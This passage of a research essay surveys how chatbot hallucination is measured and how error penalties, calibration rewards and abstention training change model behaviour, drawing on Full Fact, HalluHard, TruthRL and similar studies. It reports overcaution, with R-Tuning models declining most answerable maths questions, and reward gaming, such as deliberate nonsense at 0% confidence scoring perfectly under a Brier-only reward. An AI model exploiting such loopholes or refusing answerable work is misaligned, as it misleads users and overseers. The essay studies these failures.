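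*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026 by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, shows what such gaps look like to ordinary users. Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks, and its staff scored the answers by hand for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive civic questions. The chatbots were clearly inconsistent in a handful of cases, and more often had trouble with outdated information and with rules that differ between the four nations of the UK.

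TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news account of the report, names the five chatbots as Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. In one of its examples, several of them were asked when England last won a major football trophy and answered 2025 on some days and 2022 on others. The correct answer throughout the ten weeks was 2025, when the women's team won the European Championship. Full Fact's chief executive, Chris Morris, said the main problem was that the chatbots gave right, outdated and premature answers in the same confident tone.

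Other errors in the report had different causes. On 4 August, Gemini said that 12,210 migrants had reached the UK in small boats in the first half of 2026. This was a miscalculation from real data rather than a guess. Gemini had subtracted July's 2,316 arrivals from the total up to 1 August, 14,526, without also subtracting the arrivals of 1 August. Some chatbots also gave the weekly support rate for asylum seekers as £8.86, more than a year after it had changed to £9.95. A model that has learned the old rate can repeat it every day, so checking for consistency won't reveal the error.

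When a chatbot with web access is tested over several weeks, it may find new evidence, so changes in its answers don't necessarily show that it was guessing. In an earlier analysis, from August 2026, Full Fact found that chatbots sometimes corrected themselves a few days later and cited newly published fact checks. Those chatbots changed their answers because they had better evidence. A better test for guessing is to ask the same question many times in quick succession, starting a new conversation each time.

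### Questions with no answer

Questions about things that don't exist, like those in *PhantomBench*, are a clean test of guessing, but they may be easier to decline than the questions that cause trouble in practice.

In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) asked models about invented artworks and paper titles, and used the same question templates for real but obscure works (artworks in local galleries and papers with fewer than 50 citations). The models tended to abstain on the invented works but struggled with the obscure ones. A model that passes a test of invented names may therefore still make things up about real people and papers.

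Fan and colleagues suggest that an obscure work leaves some traces in the training text, which give the model a small chance of being right and so make guessing worthwhile under the usual scoring. The circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku could explain the result equally well, since a faint trace might be enough to make a name seem familiar and switch off the default refusal to answer without supplying the facts. The experiment can't show whether the model guesses because scoring rewards it or because it mistakes a familiar name for one it knows facts about.

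GPT-5.2 abstained significantly more when it reasoned before answering, particularly on obscure works, while the DeepSeek models tended to abstain less.

A model's abstention rate is hard to interpret unless we also know which questions it could have answered. The Open Data Institute, a British research organisation, tested 11 models on a dataset of over 22,000 questions and answers about public services, generated from the UK government's website. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* reports that the models rarely admitted to not knowing. Since every question had an answer on a public website, their low abstention rate is a problem only where their answers were wrong.

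### Checking the sources

A more direct approach is to ask a model for the grounds for its claims and check them. The main part of *HalluHard* does this with 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. A second language model asks two follow-up questions, making three turns per conversation. Except in programming, the tested models must cite a source for each factual claim. An automated judge then looks up the source, reads the full text where it can, and checks whether the source exists as described and supports the claim.

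The second check catches errors that the first would miss. In one example from Fan and colleagues, a model cited the original SimpleQA paper to support the claim that its questions cover time-sensitive knowledge. The paper exists and was cited accurately, but it says that answers should not change over time.

Across all four subjects, web search cut the hallucination rate of Claude Opus 4.5 from 60.0% to 30.2%, and that of GPT-5.2 with reasoning from 53.8% to 38.2%. The results for questions about research papers show which errors searching fixed. Each claim in the table falls into one category, and the second and third rows are calculated from the reported rates.

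| Claims about research papers | GPT-5.2, without search → with search | Claude Opus 4.5, without search → with search |
|---|---|---|
| Source is invented or wrongly described | 28.1% → 6.4% | 38.6% → 7.0% |
| Source is real but doesn't support the claim | 47.2% → 46.2% | 45.4% → 22.6% |
| Source is real and supports the claim | 24.7% → 47.4% | 16.0% → 70.4% |

Search removed most of the invented references for both models. For GPT-5.2, it barely changed the share of claims that cite a real source that doesn't support them. For Claude Opus 4.5, it roughly halved that share, but such claims were still about three times as common as invented references.

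Fan and colleagues suggest that paper titles appear widely online, while the details of a paper often appear only in its full text. Many papers are available mainly as PDF files, which the models couldn't open from their search results. A model that has seen the title but not the full text can write a correct reference but is guessing at the contents. Claude cited more encyclopedic sources and GPT cited more research papers, which may explain part of the difference between them.

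These rates differ from the share of claims that are false. *HalluHard* counts a correct fact as a hallucination if the model cites the wrong paper for it, and accepts a claim that the cited page supports even if the page is wrong. Outside programming, it doesn't score claims without a citation. The judge is also imperfect. On about 120 claims, it agreed with human annotators 87.9% of the time on whether the source supported the claim, while the two annotators agreed with each other 92.5% of the time.

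Studies of chatbots answering news questions found similar faults. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters assessed answers from four assistants for the European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (October 2025). Popular Information's *What happens when you trust AI for news* reports that 31% of the responses had serious sourcing problems and that 12% of direct quotations were inaccurate.

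Good-looking citations may even be a bad sign. The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* reports that the start-up Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions to four chatbots and concluded that the most professional-looking answers, with the strongest-looking citations, were the most likely to contain hidden factual errors. Forum AI graded the answers with its own AI model, so the finding needs independent confirmation. It is plausible, though, because an answer that makes more detailed claims has more chances to get one wrong.

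### Catching a lucky guess

An answer key can't reveal whether a correct answer was a lucky guess, but the other checks sometimes can. The table shows the result we would expect from each check when a model answers from memory.

| What lies behind the answer | Ask again several times | Ask for a source and check it | Ask the same about an invented name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-supported knowledge of a national capital | Same answer | The source supports it | The model declines |
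| A lucky guess at a birthday, drawn at random | Different dates | No source supports it | The model gives another date |
| A lucky guess that the model always repeats | Same date | No source supports it | The model may give a date just as readily |
| An outdated benefit rate | Same figure | An old page supports it, a current one doesn't | The model may decline |

The easiest check is to ask the question again, and a few repetitions can reveal a lot. If a model picks at random between Goldman and Ginet on the fake-barns question and says Ginet, it has a 1 in 32 chance of giving the same answer in all of five further attempts. If it picks a birthday at random from 365 dates, even one repetition would nearly always expose the guess.

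The repetitions need to be in separate conversations, though. Fan and colleagues found that 3–20% of the incorrect references in a first answer reappeared in later turns, because the model builds on what it has already written. Asking "Are you sure?" in the same conversation also risks a sycophantic reply.

Asking a model for its source can catch a guess that it repeats every time, but only if someone looks up the source. A model that has guessed a birth date can also invent a register of births to support it. Failing to give a source doesn't prove that the model was guessing, because it may have learned the fact from hundreds of pages without being able to name any of them.

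A tester can probe for guessing without a source to check the answer against by rewording the question, reversing it to ask who was born on a given date, or replacing the name with an invented one. If the model gives a made-up person a birthday as firmly as it gave the real one, its firm tone is no evidence that it knew the real date. But a model that declines to answer about the invented name may still have guessed the real date, because models abstain much more readily on invented works than on obscure ones. Replacing the right option in a multiple-choice question with "none of the above" is also unreliable, because Kadavath and colleagues found that even their largest model was biased against choosing it.

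An error with a consistent source in the training text is the hardest to catch by questioning the model alone. A chatbot that learned the £8.86 rate could repeat it in every new conversation and under every rewording of the question, cite a real government page that once listed it, and report high confidence. Its internal confidence would also be high, so comparing the two would not expose the error. Someone would find the mistake only by checking the answer against the current rate.

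## What changes when errors are penalised or calibration is rewarded?

Naboulsi called for experiments that change the reward during training. Several teams have now run them on small open models, and Kalai and colleagues have tested the simpler step of changing how a benchmark is marked. Penalties reduce false answers, often by more than half, but models also give fewer right answers. The gains don't always carry over to new kinds of question.

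### From a penalty to a threshold

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. If a model's best answer has probability p of being right, giving that answer earns on average

p − (1 − p)L.

This is above zero when p(1 + L) > L, so answering beats abstaining if

p > L/(1 + L) = t.

Solving for L gives L = t/(1 − t), which lets a tester choose a threshold and work out the penalty that produces it.

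| Threshold t | Penalty L | Average score for an answer that is 80% likely to be right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.6 |
| 75% | 3 | 0.2 |
| 90% | 9 | −1.0 |

The 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues misprints the penalty for a 75% confidence threshold as 2, which is the penalty for a threshold of two thirds. The formula in the same passage gives 3, as does the *Nature* version.

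A tester can create the same incentive without negative marks by giving 1 for a right answer, t for an abstention and 0 for an error. Subtracting t from each score and dividing by 1 − t gives the scores in the penalty version. Kalai and colleagues prefer to describe the scheme as a reward for abstaining because that makes the best strategy easier to see. If "I don't know" earns 75% of a mark, a guess is worth making only if it is more than 75% likely to be right.

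### Telling the model how it will be marked

Error penalties are an old idea, but testers have mostly applied them without telling the model. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question itself, which they call an open rubric in the *Nature* version. When the penalty is hidden, a model that answers whenever it is 60% sure is too cautious if the penalty is light and too rash if it is heavy, and no model can be best under every penalty unless it is always right. Stating the penalty lets one model do well under all of them by adjusting how often it abstains. Developers also have less reason to dispute a penalty that every model has been told about, even if the tester picked it at random.

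On SimpleQA with no stated scoring rule, OpenAI's small models GPT-5-mini and o4-mini answered 16.0% and 20.6% of the questions correctly. When Kalai and colleagues told both models that errors carried no penalty and that they should always guess, GPT-5-mini rose to 21.8% and overtook o4-mini, which scored 20.2%. GPT-5-mini's abstentions fell from 63.2% to 1.5%, and its wrong answers rose from 20.8% to 76.7%. It gained about one right answer for every ten additional wrong ones, which suggests that it had mostly been declining questions it would have got wrong.

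In their main experiment, Kalai and colleagues gave all 4,326 SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They wanted to know whether the scores would lead a developer to adopt the safeguard against hallucination described earlier, in which a model abstains if its two answers disagree. The table shows results with and without the safeguard. The wrong-answer figures are calculated from the published scores, so they may be off by a point.

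| Model | Right, rule not stated | Wrong, rule not stated | Score when told errors cost nothing | Score when told the rule for L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.28 → 0.09 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.44 → 0.14 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.47 → 0.15 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.30 → 0.20 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

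With GPT-5, the safeguard removed about 30 wrong answers and seven right ones per hundred questions. Most users would probably accept that trade, but plain accuracy counts only the lost right answers. Once the rule was stated, the safeguard raised every model's score.

The result when errors carried no penalty is weaker evidence than it looks. In that condition the model was told always to guess, so it couldn't abstain, and the researchers replaced the safeguard with a prompt that picked the better of the two answers. The gain therefore shows only that a second attempt helps a little.

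If we apply the one-point penalty for errors to answers that models gave without knowing about it, the safeguard still raises the scores of all four models, so its benefit doesn't depend on stating the rule. GPT-5, for example, goes from 0.05 to 0.28. Stating the rule helped the models without the safeguard. GPT-5 scored 0.18 instead of 0.05 when it knew about the penalty, and Grok 4 scored 0.22 instead of 0.02.

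The models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not enough. Without the safeguard, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have scored higher by declining every question.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence threshold. The model then has to judge how much an error would matter, and inventing the meaning of an acronym usually does less harm than inventing the weight limit of a lift. An open rubric tests whether a model can follow a stated threshold. A model that does this well could still misjudge the stakes when the user doesn't state one.

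### When models ignore the penalty

Mohamadi and colleagues got a less encouraging result from a similar instruction. They told 11 frontier models that they would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for each error and could abstain, then tested them on school mathematics, medical exams and graduate-level science. Whatever the penalty, the models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong. At a penalty of 25, a model that is right 90% of the time and never abstains averages −1.6 points per question. Reasoning models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-Reasoner were among the least responsive to the penalty.

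The two experiments used different questions and mostly different models, and either difference could explain why their results disagree. SimpleQA asks for obscure facts, and models may be better at detecting that an award winner's name is unfamiliar than at detecting a mistake in their own algebra. Mohamadi and colleagues conclude that a prompt can't override a tendency to answer learned in training. But a model with 99.5% confidence in a wrong answer should still give it when the penalty for an error is 100 points, because the confidence threshold for answering is then about 99%. Some of these models may have been following the scoring rule but with badly inflated confidence.

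### Rewarding honest confidence

A penalty pushes a model either to answer or to keep quiet. Developers can instead let it answer every question and reward it for stating its confidence accurately, which takes a proper scoring rule. The Brier score, the squared gap between confidence and outcome, is one. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states confidence q, its average Brier score is

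p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

A lower score is better, and (q − p)² is the only term that depends on the model's stated confidence, q, so the model does best by reporting q = p, its actual chance of being right. Squaring the gap is essential. If the penalty were the plain distance between confidence and outcome, a model with a 70% chance of being right would receive an average penalty of 0.42 for reporting 70% confidence and only 0.30 for reporting 100%.

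The Brier score can't safely be the whole reward, however. The remaining term, p(1 − p), is zero when an answer is certain to be right and also when it is certain to be wrong. A model could therefore get a perfect score by answering hard questions with deliberate nonsense and stating 0% confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, point out this risk in two earlier training methods. Their own method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), adds a point for being right:

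reward = correctness − (q − correctness)²,

where correctness is 1 or 0. On average this comes to p² − (q − p)². Honest reporting makes the second term zero and leaves p², which is larger for likelier answers. The model therefore does best by giving its most likely answer and stating its true chance of being right.

| Response | Average reward |
|---|---|
| A date that is 70% likely, stated at 70% | 0.49 |
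| The same date, stated at 100% | 0.40 |
| A blind guess at a birthday, stated at 1 in 365 | 0.000008 |
| A deliberately wrong date, stated at 0% | 0 |
| A blind guess at a birthday, stated at 100% | −0.99 |

RLCR rewards a model more for saying "I'd only be guessing, but perhaps 3 July" than for a flat "3 July", which right-or-wrong marking never does. It doesn't teach the model to withhold an answer, because an honestly labelled guess always earns slightly more than zero.

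The choice of scoring rule matters, even among proper ones. Damani and colleagues show that log loss, which has no upper limit, can reward a deliberate mistake more than an honest answer. If log loss replaces the Brier term, a model that has probability p of being right and reports that confidence gets an average reward of p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p). This is negative for any p between zero and about 65%, so a model with a 60% chance of being right would do better by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence, which scores zero.

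Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, on 20,000 questions that each came with eight paragraphs. They had removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often had incomplete evidence. They compared RLCR with the usual 1/0 reward, both on questions like these and on six other datasets.

| | Accuracy, trained task | Calibration error, trained task | Accuracy, other tasks | Calibration error, other tasks |
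|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| 1/0 reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error on the trained task and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. On the other tasks, the 1/0 reward made calibration worse than before training, and the model's stated confidence became no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones (an AUROC of 0.50, compared with 0.68 for RLCR).

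RLCR also has the model write an analysis of its own uncertainty, which might have produced the gain by itself. But prompting the 1/0 model to write the same analysis reduced its calibration error on the trained task only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an error of 0.09 even without the analysis, so most of the gain came from the reward.

An error of 0.21 on unfamiliar tasks is still large. Damani and colleagues also asked the model the same question repeatedly and added up the confidence it gave to each different answer. Since only one answer can be right, the total should be at most 100%. On unfamiliar questions it was often higher, as it would be if a model gave three different birthdays and claimed to be 60% sure of each.

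### Eight answers, with a penalty

The earlier example of group training had one right answer, six wrong ones and one "I don't know". Under the 1/0 reward, training discouraged the abstention as much as it discouraged each wrong answer. If each wrong answer instead scores −1, the average reward is −0.625 and the standard deviation is about 0.70.

| Answer | Number | Reward | Advantage of each | Total advantage |
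|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | 1 | +2.33 | +2.33 |
| Wrong | 6 | −1 | −0.54 | −3.23 |
| "I don't know" | 1 | 0 | +0.90 | +0.90 |

Abstaining now has a positive advantage, and the seven attempts' advantages add up to an equal negative amount. If all seven attempts are wrong, the abstention's advantage rises to +2.65, whereas the 1/0 reward gave no training signal in this case. If all seven are right, its advantage is −2.65, the same as under the 1/0 reward, so training still discourages needless abstention. In general, abstaining has a positive advantage when the group's average reward is below zero, which happens when there are fewer than L right answers for every wrong one.

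The penalty has no effect if none of the eight answers is an abstention. With one right answer and seven wrong ones, the advantages are +2.65 and −0.38 whether a wrong answer earns 0, −1 or −9, because the method compares each answer only with the rest of its group. A model that never abstains therefore never learns that abstaining would have earned a higher reward. Likewise, a model that always abstains gets eight equal rewards and never learns that it could have answered.

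### Changing only the reward

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment closest to the one Naboulsi asked for. They trained two open models using group relative policy optimisation with two different rewards. One treated abstentions like errors, while the other, TruthRL, gave 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. They trained on one set of factual questions and tested on that set and three others, with and without retrieved documents. The table gives the average percentages of right and wrong answers.

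| Model | Before training: right, wrong | Abstention treated as an error: right, wrong | TruthRL: right, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B, from memory | 32.1, 53.1 | 36.7, 63.3 | 31.0, 20.5 |
| Llama3.1-8B, with documents | 37.7, 54.1 | 52.2, 47.7 | 44.4, 18.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, from memory | 22.7, 61.4 | 28.6, 70.6 | 18.6, 12.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, with documents | 38.6, 46.5 | 47.9, 50.1 | 37.6, 14.6 |

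These results are strong evidence for the incentive explanation, at least for small models. The right-or-wrong reward almost eliminated abstentions, and in three of the four rows the model made more false claims than before training. TruthRL cut false claims by more than half in every row. The reward was the only planned difference between the two versions, so it almost certainly caused the gap in their results.

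TruthRL also gave 5.7 to 10.3 fewer right answers per hundred questions than the other reward, so a developer who selected models by accuracy would reject it every time.

On questions that almost no method could answer, the TruthRL version of Llama rightly abstained 84.5% of the time and was wrong 15.5% of the time, while the version trained on the right-or-wrong reward was wrong almost every time. But on MuSiQue, a set of multi-step questions, TruthRL gave more wrong answers than right ones in all four settings, so it would have done better by its own scoring if it had declined every question. When Llama answered from memory, it gave about twice as many wrong answers as right ones.

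Wei and colleagues also tried rewarding abstention with 0.5 points and penalising it by 0.5. With a right answer worth 1 and an error −1, a model maximises its expected reward by answering only when its chance of being right is above 75% in the first case and 25% in the second. Models abstained on 33.7% of questions when trained with the abstention reward and 15.4% when trained with the penalty, compared with 24.0% for the neutral reward, which gives abstentions zero. Wei and colleagues recommend the neutral reward because it gave the best overall score. But that score also gives abstentions zero, so it was likely to favour a model trained on the same rule.

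### Different penalties, different models

Mohamadi and colleagues tested a wider range of penalties in a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. With a penalty of 1, the model they trained on logic puzzles abstained on about 60% of the hard puzzles and 10% of the easy ones, and its errors fell from about 15% to below 2%. The effect was smaller on mathematics.

| Penalty in training (mathematics) | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
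|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 89% | 11.4% | almost none |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | about 6% |
| 10 | about 63% | 2.75% | 34.4% |

A penalty of 1 removed nearly half the errors with almost no loss of right answers. Compared with no penalty, a penalty of 10 removed about nine errors per hundred problems but also lost about 26 right answers. That is worth doing only if one error does at least as much harm as about three right answers do good.

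A heavy penalty can also train a model to abstain too much. With a penalty of 10, the puzzle model abstained on 97% of even the easy puzzles for a time, then recovered. With a penalty of 20, it ended up abstaining on everything. A model that is still bad at the puzzles earns the most reward by declining them, and once every answer in a group is "I don't know", the rewards no longer train it to try.

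The researchers also trained one mathematics model on a range of penalties and told it each time which one applied. Open rubrics test this ability to adjust to a stated penalty. The model abstained more when the stated penalty was higher, but its abstention rate moved by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 points between the separately trained models. Training on the average penalty of 3.6 worked slightly better. Teaching a model to follow a stated threshold may therefore be harder than teaching it one fixed level of caution.

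Abstentions do less harm if another model can take over. Mohamadi and colleagues gave each mathematics problem to the most cautious model first and, if it abstained, to the next most cautious. This chain, which stopped before reaching the model trained without a penalty, got 88.5% of problems right and 6.9% wrong, and needed about one and a half attempts per problem. It matched the accuracy of the model that never abstained and made about 40% fewer errors.

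In the same paper, the penalised models also scored higher than a version of RLCR that abstained when its stated confidence was too low, except when errors carried no penalty. The team that invented one of the two methods ran the comparison, and they tested only mathematics.

### Training the model or checking its answers

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, October 2026) compared penalised training with a separate checker. The study used Qwen3-14B, an open model, on short factual questions from TriviaQA and scored it at thresholds of 65% and 85%, which the model hadn't seen in training.

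The experiments tested four versions of reinforcement learning, which differed in how many answers they compared at a time, whether each question came with one threshold or several, and whether the penalty matched the threshold in the prompt. Each version was run three times from different random starting points. None of these changes gave a consistent gain, and a version that looked better in one run could look worse in another.

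To build the checker, which they call a selector, they trained a copy of the original model on 8,000 of the original's answers, each marked right or wrong, to estimate the probability that an answer was correct. They left the original model unchanged. The system shows the answer if this estimate is above the threshold and otherwise returns "I don't know". They compared the selector with a filter that uses less compute, which asks the original model whether its own answer is true and then calibrates the result.

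| System | TriviaQA: questions answered | TriviaQA: answers that were wrong | NQ-Open: questions answered | NQ-Open: answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, told the threshold | 79.4% | 42.9% | 57.1% | 74.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, version with the best average score | 27.6% | 22.1% | 10.0% | 48.5% |
| Filter using the model's own confidence | 20.2% | 23.0% | 10.7% | 63.6% |
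| Selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 9.5% | 43.0% |

On TriviaQA, the selector answered more questions than the filter and got fewer of them wrong, and it did better in all three runs. Training three selectors took under two hours, while the twelve reinforcement-learning runs took almost 24.

All four versions of reinforcement learning in the study penalised errors, so the inconclusive comparisons are between ways of applying a penalty and don't show that penalties fail. All four also gave far fewer wrong answers than the untrained model with the same prompt. In an earlier phase of the project, Terven and colleagues compared a penalised reward with a 1/0 reward on three models and two sets of questions. The penalised reward did better in all six cases when the scoring penalised errors. The researchers suggest that groups of answers that were all attempts may have weakened the training signal, but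 they haven't shown that this caused the variation between runs.

The transfer result is more worrying, because 43% of the answers that the selector let through on NQ-Open, a set of questions people had typed into Google, were wrong. That is far too many for thresholds of 65% and 85%, and a system that always abstained would have scored higher. The selector still ranked right answers above wrong ones better than the filter did, but its probabilities, calibrated on TriviaQA, were too high for NQ-Open.

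### Mistakes in marking cost more

Terven and colleagues marked an answer right only if it matched a listed answer. A person who reviewed a sample with help from ChatGPT found that 40 of the 62 answers marked wrong were right. The researchers chose the sample to cover different kinds of cases, so it doesn't give the overall error rate. Correcting these marks barely changed the TriviaQA result.

Such mistakes matter more once errors carry a penalty, because a right answer that the grader rejects then loses L points instead of earning nothing. If the grader rejects a share r of right answers and accepts no wrong ones, answering pays only when

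p > t/(1 − r).

With a confidence threshold of 75% and a grader that rejects one right answer in ten, a model should answer only if it is more than 83% sure. If the grader rejects three in ten, the required confidence is above 100%, so the model should never answer. High penalties therefore work better for questions with unambiguous answers, such as sums, than for questions about people and events.

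### Models that decline too much

Some methods for reducing hallucination can make a model refuse nearly every question. R-Tuning, which several of these studies use for comparison, fine-tunes a model to express uncertainty on training questions it can't answer. Wei and colleagues used it to train a model on factual questions, then tested the model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The model abstained on 91.3% of the problems and got 2.4% right, down from 83.0% before training. A version trained with TruthRL on the same factual questions got 84.6% right and made slightly fewer errors than the original model.

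An and Xu found a similar pattern on factual questions. They trained Llama3-8B-Instruct on Pararel, a set of fill-in-the-blank facts, and tested it on that set and three others. Their own method, FISCORE, samples ten answers and groups those with the same meaning. It rewards the model for saying "sure" if at least five answers agree, and "unsure" otherwise. The figures below show accuracy, counting "unsure" as abstaining.

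| Test questions | Before training | R-Tuning | FISCORE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pararel (used in training) | 48.8% | 40.5% | 59.4% |
| TriviaQA | 68.4% | 26.3% | 61.7% |
| Natural Questions | 37.1% | 10.8% | 21.7% |
| SciQ | 65.3% | 14.6% | 52.4% |

R-Tuning lowered the model's score by about eight points on familiar questions and by between 26 and 51 on unfamiliar ones. The model seems to have learned to express uncertainty about anything unlike its training data, whether or not it could answer correctly. FISCORE lowered the score much less, though the model still lost many correct answers on the other three sets.

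FISCORE's confidence reward needs no answer key, which makes it easy to apply, but it rewards confidence whenever a model's answers agree, even if they are wrong. A model that gave 3 July every time would earn the reward for saying "sure". An and Xu add a separate reward for correct answers, partly to stop a model from earning the confidence reward by settling on a single wrong answer.

### Who chooses the penalty?

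Choosing a penalty means judging how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer, and people will disagree about that. SimpleQA's developers dropped their proposed penalty partly because any particular number seemed arbitrary. Kalai and colleagues write that an ideal penalty would reflect the harm an error does, but they consider this impractical because the harm depends on the question, the product and the user.

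The choice of penalty can reverse a ranking. Mohamadi and colleagues scored their puzzle models under penalties the models hadn't been trained for. With no penalty for errors, the model trained without a penalty did best, with an average score of 0.84. With a penalty of 20 points per error, the same model scored −2.36 and the one trained with a penalty of 10 scored 0.56. Reporting results at several stated penalties, as Kalai and colleagues do, avoids picking one penalty for everybody. But it gives a leaderboard several rankings, and readers may go back to the one with no penalty.

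### Long answers

Nearly all these experiments used questions with one short answer, which a grader can mark as right, wrong or an abstention. A biography or a page of medical advice doesn't fit that scheme because it can be partly right. If a biography contains 20 independent claims and each is 95% likely to be true, the chance that all of them are true is only 36%. If one error made the whole biography wrong, a model with a 50% confidence threshold should refuse to write it, even though 19 of the 20 claims would be true on average.

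Scoring each claim separately would make more sense, because the model could then drop the claims it doubts and keep the rest. A single penalty for errors also penalises a slightly wrong date as heavily as an invented court case. Kalai and colleagues note that it would be natural to count degrees of error in long answers, and that a speaker can show doubt in many ways, such as hedging, leaving out a detail or asking a question, but their analysis covers neither.

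Stated percentages would solve part of the problem, but few people want to read them after every sentence. The preprint's example is a chatbot that says it is "1/365 certain" of somebody's birthday. RLCR avoids this by putting one number at the end of a short answer, but its results don't show whether a model would learn to express the right amount of doubt about each claim in a long answer.

### Who uses penalised scoring

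Outside research papers, the clearest examples of penalising errors come from Anthropic and Artificial Analysis. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports a net score that subtracts one point for each wrong answer, and Artificial Analysis's AA-Omniscience benchmark uses the same penalty. AA-Omniscience doesn't tell models the size of the penalty, so it is only partly an open rubric. OpenAI's guidelines rank abstentions above wrong answers but don't set the size of the penalty, which could be 0.01 or 100.

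Kalai and colleagues don't think special hallucination tests are enough, because such tests rarely appear on the main leaderboards. They want stated penalties for errors in the tests that developers already advertise, such as SWE-bench, where a model could decline to submit a repair it wasn't sure of. The habit of reporting plain accuracy is hard to change even where a test already separates errors from abstentions. They cite Google's announcement of Gemini 3, which used plain accuracy as the headline result for SimpleQA.

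It is harder to tell what developers reward in training. The TruthRL team, most of whom worked at Meta, published their code, so other developers can use the method. They don't say in the paper whether Meta trains its own chatbots that way.

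## How do these objectives differ from what human inquirers aim at?

People also have to decide how much they mind being wrong. The philosopher William James, in *The Will to Believe* (1897), argued that anyone who wants knowledge aims both to believe what is true and to avoid believing what is false, and that these aims can conflict. Someone who believes everything they hear picks up many errors along with many truths, but they could avoid every error only by believing nothing, and then they would learn nothing.

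James was replying to the English mathematician W. K. Clifford, who held that it is always wrong to believe anything on insufficient evidence. James compared this to a general telling his soldiers to stay out of battle forever rather than risk a single wound.

### The price of an error

Suppose a true belief has value T, a false one has value −E, and suspending judgement has value 0. By the same arithmetic as for error penalties, believing has a higher expected value than suspending judgement when the probability of being right is above E/(T + E). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) credits this result to Carl Hempel and, more recently, to Kenny Easwaran and Kevin Dorst. If T is 1 and E equals the penalty L, this threshold is the same as the benchmark threshold.

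Binary grading sets E to zero, so the threshold is also zero. This grading keeps James's aim of believing truth but drops his aim of avoiding error. James himself kept both, since he admitted to his own "horror of being duped", and the theory in the encyclopedia requires both T and E to be positive.

Dropping the second aim also removes a reason to be consistent. DeepSeek-V3 gave three dates for Kalai's birthday, at most one of which could be right. If a correct answer earns one point, an error loses one, and "I don't know" scores 0, three different dates score −1 at best, so "I don't know" is certain to do better. Under binary grading, the three dates score 0 at worst and 1 at best, so contradicting yourself loses no points. Richard Pettigrew finds something similar in *Jamesian epistemology formalised* (2015). If a true belief adds at least as much value as a false one takes away, believing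 both a claim and its negation isn't ruled out, because no alternative is better in every case.

James defended going beyond the evidence only when a choice is momentous, can't be put off and can't be settled by evidence, though he is sometimes read as defending believing whatever you like. One of his examples is trusting that a new acquaintance likes you, because your trust may help to make it true. Guessing that Kalai was born on 3 July doesn't make it true, and James wouldn't have recommended it. He thought we can wait for evidence in science and in most human affairs. Binary grading gives no more credit for waiting than for being wrong, even on trivial questions.

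Neither James nor the formula specifies how heavily to weigh an error. Suppose two people have the same evidence, which makes a claim 65% likely. If the first sets T at 2 and E at 3, the threshold is 60% and they should believe the claim. If the second sets T at 1 and E at 2, the threshold is about 67% and they should suspend judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this example to show that people who agree on the evidence can rationally believe different things. We should therefore expect people to disagree about the right penalty for a benchmark, but the disagreement is about how far above zero it should be.

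### Saying less instead of nothing

Believing and suspending judgement aren't the only options, because an inquirer can also settle for a vaguer conclusion. The philosopher Isaac Levi built this into his account of inquiry, which trades the value of information against the risk of error. Olsson (2006), in *Potential Answers*, illustrates it with a liquid that will turn red, white or blue after a chemical reaction. In Levi's theory, the value of accepting a conclusion A is

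Q(A) − qM(A).

Q(A) is the probability of A on the inquirer's evidence. M(A) is high for uninformative conclusions, and in this example it is the share of the three colours that A leaves open. The number q, between 0 and 1, is the inquirer's boldness. Suppose red has a probability of 90%, white 9% and blue 1%.

| Conclusion | Probability | Value at boldness 0.2 | Value at boldness 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
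| Red | 90% | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Red or white | 99% | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Red, white or blue (no conclusion) | 100% | 0.80 | 0.70 |

An inquirer with a boldness above 0.27 should predict red. Between 0.03 and 0.27, the inquirer should say only that it will be red or white, and below 0.03, the inquirer should draw no conclusion.

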